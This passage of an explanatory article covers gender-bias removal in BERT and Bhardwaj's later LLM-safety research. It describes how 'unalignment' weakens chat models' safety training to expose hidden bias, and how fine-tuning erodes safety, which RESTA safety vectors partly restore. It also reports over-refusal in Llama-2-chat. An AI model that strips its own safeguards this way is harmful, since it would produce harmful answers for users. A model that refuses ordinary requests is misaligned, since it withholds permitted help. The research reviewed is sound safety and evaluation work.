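These guarantees cover only linear classifiers. After INLP reduced a linear classifier to chance accuracy on static embeddings, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small nonlinear network that recovered gender with 85 percent accuracy. The regressors in the BERT study are nonlinear too, so even a perfect linear eraser wouldn't guarantee equal scores. *Shielded Representations* (2023) responds to this problem by using a nonlinear network to identify what to remove. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the vectors.

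*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) treats LEACE and a successor, SPLINCE, which also tries to preserve information needed for the task, as special cases of one framework. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), He, Li and colleagues identified a more basic problem. Suppose most nurses in a dataset are women and most engineers are men. If the vectors still distinguish nurses from engineers, the average vectors for women and men will differ for that reason alone. An eraser can make these averages equal only by pushing women and men apart within each profession, where a classifier can then detect gender. He and colleagues prove that linear methods cannot avoid this conflict when the task and the attribute are associated. In tests on photographs and chest X-rays, they found that attributes erased by LEACE were still detectable among images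 with the same task label.

Bhardwaj and colleagues' method arguably avoids this problem, because their two sentences differ only in gender, so the direction they find shouldn't be mixed up with profession. The drawback is that there is no reason to expect the method to remove stereotypes about professions, which was Gonen and Goldberg's concern.

### Retraining on balanced text

Another option is to change BERT itself by training it further on text in which women and men appear in the same roles. Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020), in *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, swapped the gendered words and first names in 4,454 Wikipedia passages and fine-tuned BERT-base on the result. They then used the fill-in-the-blank method of Kurita and colleagues to score BERT's associations between professions and gendered words.

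For 20 professions that are almost entirely male in the United States, the difference between the male and female scores fell from 0.99 to 0.08. For 20 mostly female professions, it fell from 1.18 to 0.50. In 20 professions with about equal numbers of women and men, BERT favoured men by 0.40 before the retraining and women by 0.13 afterwards. The original preference for men fits the results for neutral words in Bhardwaj and colleagues' classifier test, where male also seemed to be the default. The measurement didn't work in German, where the grammatical gender of a job title already indicates whether the person is a man or a woman.

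In *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025) used fewer than 7,000 news sentences to reduce gender bias in BERT. Half of the sentences were gender-swapped copies of the other half. Their bias score compares the probabilities of "he" and "she" in 51 sentence templates for each of 60 occupations. A score of 0 means the two pronouns are equally likely, and each additional point doubles the ratio between their probabilities. BERT-base's score fell from 1.27 to 0.08, so for a typical occupation the favoured pronoun went from about 2.4 times as likely as the other to 1.06 times. The model's accuracy at classifying film reviews stayed at about 92 percent.

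The drop is impressive, but Hossain and colleagues chose training sentences that mentioned the same 60 occupations they used in the test. They also trained separate models for "he" and "she", for "his" and "her", and for first names. The score therefore doesn't show that the effect extends to other occupations, or that a single model can be balanced on all three.

These results don't show whether retraining works better than subtraction, because the retraining studies measured which words BERT predicts, while Bhardwaj and colleagues measured the scores of regressors built on top of it. Subtraction uses far fewer resources, since it needs only two sentences and thirteen stored directions and doesn't change BERT's parameters. Retraining can address stereotypes that a single direction misses, and Gonen and Goldberg thought that removing bias during training was the right approach in principle.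 But neither retraining study reports whether stereotyped words still cluster by gender afterwards, so Gonen and Goldberg's objection could apply to retraining too.

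## From gender bias to the safety of large language models

After the BERT paper, Bhardwaj published little on social bias for about two years. Bhardwaj's ACL Anthology page lists papers from 2021 to mid-2023 on other problems: whether a model's attention weights (the numbers that set how much each token draws on the others) can explain its predictions, how to learn prompts as vectors, how to train one model to imitate several others, and how to adapt a model to a new subject by adding small modules called adapters. The closest to the gender work is a 2023 paper on rewriting a text from one domain to suit another by masking its domain-specific words and having a model fill the blanks. This resembles swapping "she" for "he", but the aim was to make classifiers more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text.

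Bhardwaj's safety papers begin in August 2023. Bhardwaj gathers seven of them in *LLM Safety*, a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The earliest is about red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The collection doesn't include the BERT paper. Bhardwaj and various co-authors also don't cite it in the three later papers closest to it: a 2023 paper on hidden bias, a 2024 paper on restoring safety and a 2025 study of financial advice.

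Bhardwaj brought bias and safety together at the end of the doctorate. In *AI metrics beyond performance*, the abstract for a thesis defence in January 2025, Bhardwaj (2025) treats unsafe behaviour and bias as failures that researchers overlook when they measure only how well a system does its task. But the abstract presents the safety methods first and puts the BERT study under the heading of trust, next to two projects on explaining models' predictions. Bhardwaj does not claim there that the gender work led to the safety work.

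The thesis links the two subjects, but it was written after the work on both, so the idea that the gender bias research led to the safety research is an inference. It is plausible, since Poria supervised both and both concern what a model has absorbed from its training text. But the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which turned many language researchers towards safety, would explain the timing at least as well.

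### A definition of safety that includes bias

The link between gender bias and safety is clearest in *Language Model Unalignment* (Bhardwaj and Poria, October 2023), which defines a safe model as both harmless and unbiased. A harmless model doesn't help with harmful requests, and an unbiased one shows no preference for one group or category over another. The paper's first example of bias is a gender stereotype, associating doctors with men and nurses with women. Other examples include racial stereotypes and preferring Joe Biden to Donald Trump on economic policy. Safety alignment is training meant to make a model harmless and unbiased while keeping it useful.

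The BERT paper tried to delete gender information from the model, but by 2023 Bhardwaj and Poria thought that removing everything that could lead to harmful or biased behaviour would probably make a model less useful. For example, the chemistry a model needs to explain how aspirin is made also applies to illegal drugs. They instead wanted alignment to change how the model behaves while altering only a small part of the information it stores.

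Bhardwaj and Poria wrote XEquiTest to measure the bias half of the definition. It is a set of 101 questions that invite a chat model to take sides or apply a stereotype. One gender question is which job, engineering or secretarial, is more commonly associated with men and which with women. GPT-4 judged the answers, and the researchers judged those it declined to assess. The table gives the number of biased answers from unmodified models.

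| Model | Political (20 questions) | Racial (21) | Gender (20) | Religious (40) | Total (101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 6 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| Llama-2-chat-13B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| ChatGPT | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Vicuna-1-7B | 4 | 16 | 18 | 9 | 47 |
| Vicuna-1-13B | 16 | 14 | 15 | 20 | 65 |
| Vicuna-2-7B | 20 | 18 | 19 | 15 | 72 |
| Vicuna-2-13B | 5 | 9 | 19 | 12 | 45 |

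The Vicuna models are open models trained to imitate ChatGPT's answers, with no safety alignment of their own. On gender, they gave 15 to 19 biased answers out of 20. Gender was also ChatGPT's weakest category. The samples are small, though, so even 0 biased answers out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 percent.

XEquiTest covers stereotypes about occupations, which the sentences in the BERT study left out. But unlike the swap test in that study, it requires someone to decide what counts as a biased answer, and that can be hard. The question about engineers and secretaries is about what people commonly associate with each gender, so "engineering: male" may accurately describe a stereotype that the model doesn't apply to anyone.

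The surest way for a model to pass is to decline to answer. Llama-2-chat was known for declining too often, and Bhardwaj and Poria mention an earlier finding that its largest version refused to say where to buy a can of Coke. Llama-2-chat's low counts may be due as much to these refusals as to any lack of stereotypes.

### Whether the bias was already there

When Bhardwaj and Poria weakened the safety alignment of ChatGPT and the Llama-2-chat models, biased answers became common. They concluded that the models had acquired the bias during earlier training and that alignment had only hidden it.

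Some of the evidence fits this reading. The Vicuna models had no alignment that could mask their bias, and they gave biased answers openly. In later research on fine-tuning, Ao, Dong and colleagues (2025) note in *Safe Pruning LoRA* that fine-tuning can compromise safety alignment even when the training data are benign. Benign data can't teach a model how to do harm, so at least some of the unsafe behaviour that follows must come from what the model already contained.

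The results for the newer Vicuna models are harder to explain. After the same intervention, the number of biased answers fell from 72 to 63 in the smaller model and from 45 to 34 in the larger one. In the larger model, political bias rose from 5 answers to 10 while gender bias fell from 19 to 14. If the intervention only removed a cover, models without one should have stayed about the same. Either the intervention itself changed the answers, or the counts vary a good deal from run to run. Bhardwaj and Poria report no repeated runs that would show which.

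The intervention could also create apparent bias in a simpler way. A model that no longer declines to answer will respond to every question, so if it is asked which of two politicians would lead better, any choice looks like a preference. In one sample answer, the altered ChatGPT gives the probabilities that a rich neighbour belongs to each of seven racial categories, and they add up to 1.8. That looks more like improvisation than a belief stored during training. Rewording each question and reordering the options would help distinguish real preferences from improvised answers, since a real preference should survive such changes.

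Bhardwaj and Poria accept part of this objection. They write that pushing the intervention too far may change a model's internal properties more than it uncovers hidden harms. For gender, their reading is probably mostly right, because Kurita and colleagues and Bartl and colleagues had found associations between gender and occupation in BERT without any such intervention. ChatGPT's gender count also rose only from 6 to 8, so most of what the test could find there was visible before the intervention. Its political count rose from 2 to 20, and forced choices could most easily be mistaken for hidden opinions in that category.

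### Restoring safety by adding a vector

Companies often fine-tune chat models for their own purposes, and the loss of safety that Ao and colleagues describe can be large. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, measured it on Llama-2-chat-7B with CatQA, a set of 550 harmful questions in 11 categories. GPT-4 judged about 2 percent of the original model's responses harmful. The figure rose to 31 percent after fine-tuning on mathematics problems and 46 percent after fine-tuning on programming tasks, although nothing in the training data called for harmful answers.

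Their remedy, RESTA (short for "restoring safety through task arithmetic"), works on the model's weights, which one can treat as a single very long vector. Bhardwaj and colleagues take the weights of the aligned model and subtract those of a copy whose alignment has been weakened. The result is the safety vector:

δ_safe = θ_aligned − θ_weakened

They then add a fraction γ of it to the weights of the fine-tuned model:

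θ_restored = θ_fine-tuned + γ · δ_safe

In most of the experiments γ is 0.5. Adding the safety vector takes no further training, and the same vector is used for every task. Alignment teaches a model to be helpful as well as safe, so subtracting the weights from before alignment would give a vector that mixes the two.

An optional extra step, called DARE, sets a random 30 percent of the changes made by fine-tuning to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/0.7 to compensate. The idea is that many of these changes are redundant, and that dropping some makes the safety vector more effective.

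Three existing sets of harmful questions are a fairer test than CatQA, because Bhardwaj and colleagues had used some of CatQA's questions to compute the vector. They averaged the results on these sets over five kinds of fine-tuning: general instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, programming, and mathematics. RESTA cut harmful responses from 18.6 to 5.1 percent when fine-tuning had trained only a small number of added weights, and from 9.2 to 1.5 percent when it had changed all the weights. The 5.1 percent figure includes DARE. The 1.5 percent figure is close to the average without DARE, which made results slightly worse when all the weights had been changed.

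Task scores fell only slightly, by about 2.4 percent of their value in the first setting and 0.5 percent in the second. But the repair was often incomplete. On CatQA, the models with added weights still gave harmful responses to 12 percent of questions, about six times the original rate. For the model trained on Chinese instructions, adding the whole vector instead of half of it brought safety close to the original level with little further loss in task scores, so adding more of the vector might help in other cases too. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested only one model, with 7 billion parameters, and acknowledge that larger ones might behave differently.

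Safety also carried over to other languages, but less fully. On the Vietnamese version of CatQA, RESTA cut harmful responses from 54 to 27 percent in the models with added weights, compared with 10 percent for the original Llama-2. The Chinese results need some caution because one set of figures exactly repeats the Vietnamese ones, which looks like a copying error. Other researchers have since tried language-specific vectors. In a conference talk, *Safety Alignment of LLMs*, Mukherjee (2025) reported that such vectors reduced the success rate of attacks from 60 to 10 percent across several languages.

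### How RESTA compares with removing a gender direction

RESTA clearly resembles the method in the BERT paper. The BERT method starts with a female and a male sentence, and RESTA starts with an aligned and a weakened model. Each pair is meant to differ in only one property. Both methods subtract one member of the pair from the other and treat the result as a direction that represents that property. They then change a model by simple arithmetic, without retraining it.

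The two methods use different arithmetic, though. The BERT method subtracts more from some embeddings than from others, which is how (2, 1) and (5, 5) became identical in the earlier example. RESTA changes the weights once, by a fixed amount. Adding (0.3, 0.4), half of that example's direction, to the same two vectors gives (2.3, 1.4) and (5.3, 5.4), which are as far apart as before. Projection therefore guarantees that the embeddings have no component left along one direction, while RESTA only moves the model towards safety, by an amount that has to be tuned. If γ is too small, some of the harm remains, and if it is too large, the model may become less capable.

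There is also no evidence that one method grew out of the other. Bhardwaj and colleagues say they were inspired by task arithmetic, a 2022 technique that strengthens or weakens a model's ability by adding or subtracting differences between weights.

### The swap test in financial advice

*Evaluating AI for Finance* (Chawla, Bhutada et al., 2025), a study from Bhardwaj's company, Walled AI, tests how eight language models rate the amount of investment risk a person can take on. Like the Equity Evaluation Corpus, it changes the person's gender to see whether the score changes. Bhardwaj is one of the study's eleven authors and a lead contributor.

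They wrote 1,720 investor profiles, 43 for each of 40 names, with two female and two male names from each of ten countries. A formula gives each profile a correct score between −14 and 28 by adding up points for things like age, income, debt and investment experience, but not country or gender. The emotion sentences had no such correct answer, so with the profiles they can check accuracy as well as equal treatment.

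No model favoured one gender in every country. The differences that Chawla and colleagues highlight are mostly between 0.3 and 1 point, and a full point is about 2.4 percent of the scale, similar to the gaps in the BERT study. Some of the leans are still fairly regular. Llama 3.1 rated men as more tolerant of risk in eight of the ten countries when the profiles were moderate, but rated women as more tolerant in nine of the ten when the profiles were aggressive. Some BERT regressors similarly reversed their lean from one layer to the next, and in both cases the leans may be due to chance. Each country has only 86 profiles for each gender, spread over three levels of risk, and Chawla and colleagues report no significance tests.

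The differences between countries are small too. Chawla and colleagues write in their abstract that GPT-4o gives higher risk scores to Nigerian and Indonesian profiles. In their averages, Indonesia ranks first but Nigeria only fifth, behind Sweden, the United States and Singapore. They also conclude that the models violate AI and finance regulations, but the gaps are too small to support that conclusion.

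The plain errors are much larger. The ideal score for cautious investors was −5, but the models' averages ranged from 2 to nearly 8. GPT-4o mini's average fell in the range for moderate investors. A cautious woman and a cautious man who relied on it might get the same score and both end up with investments too risky for them, a failure that no swap test would detect.

### Tools and products

Most of Bhardwaj's recent work deals with safety more broadly. *WalledEval* (Gupta, Yau and colleagues, 2024) describes a toolkit, also from Walled AI, that runs more than 35 safety tests on a language model. The paper lists bias among the harms that such testing should cover, but its experiments concern harmful answers and needless refusals. One new test uses 100 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts set in Singapore. For each prompt, the model has to say whether it would answer. Llama 2 7B chose correctly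 only 15.5 percent of the time. A model that always declined would score 50 percent, so over-caution alone can't explain the result, and Llama probably often failed to pick either option.

*OffTopicEval* (2025), by Lei, Gumma, Bhardwaj and others, deals with chatbots that answer requests outside the job they were set up to do. ML Anthology's *Bhardwaj, Rishabh* page lists it as a paper at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

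Walled AI sells related protections to businesses. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which also funded the investment study, lists three Walled AI products in a directory entry from December 2025. One keeps confidential data from leaving a company, another blocks attacks and off-topic requests, and the third checks whether a model's answers are accurate. The entry doesn't mention gender or social bias.
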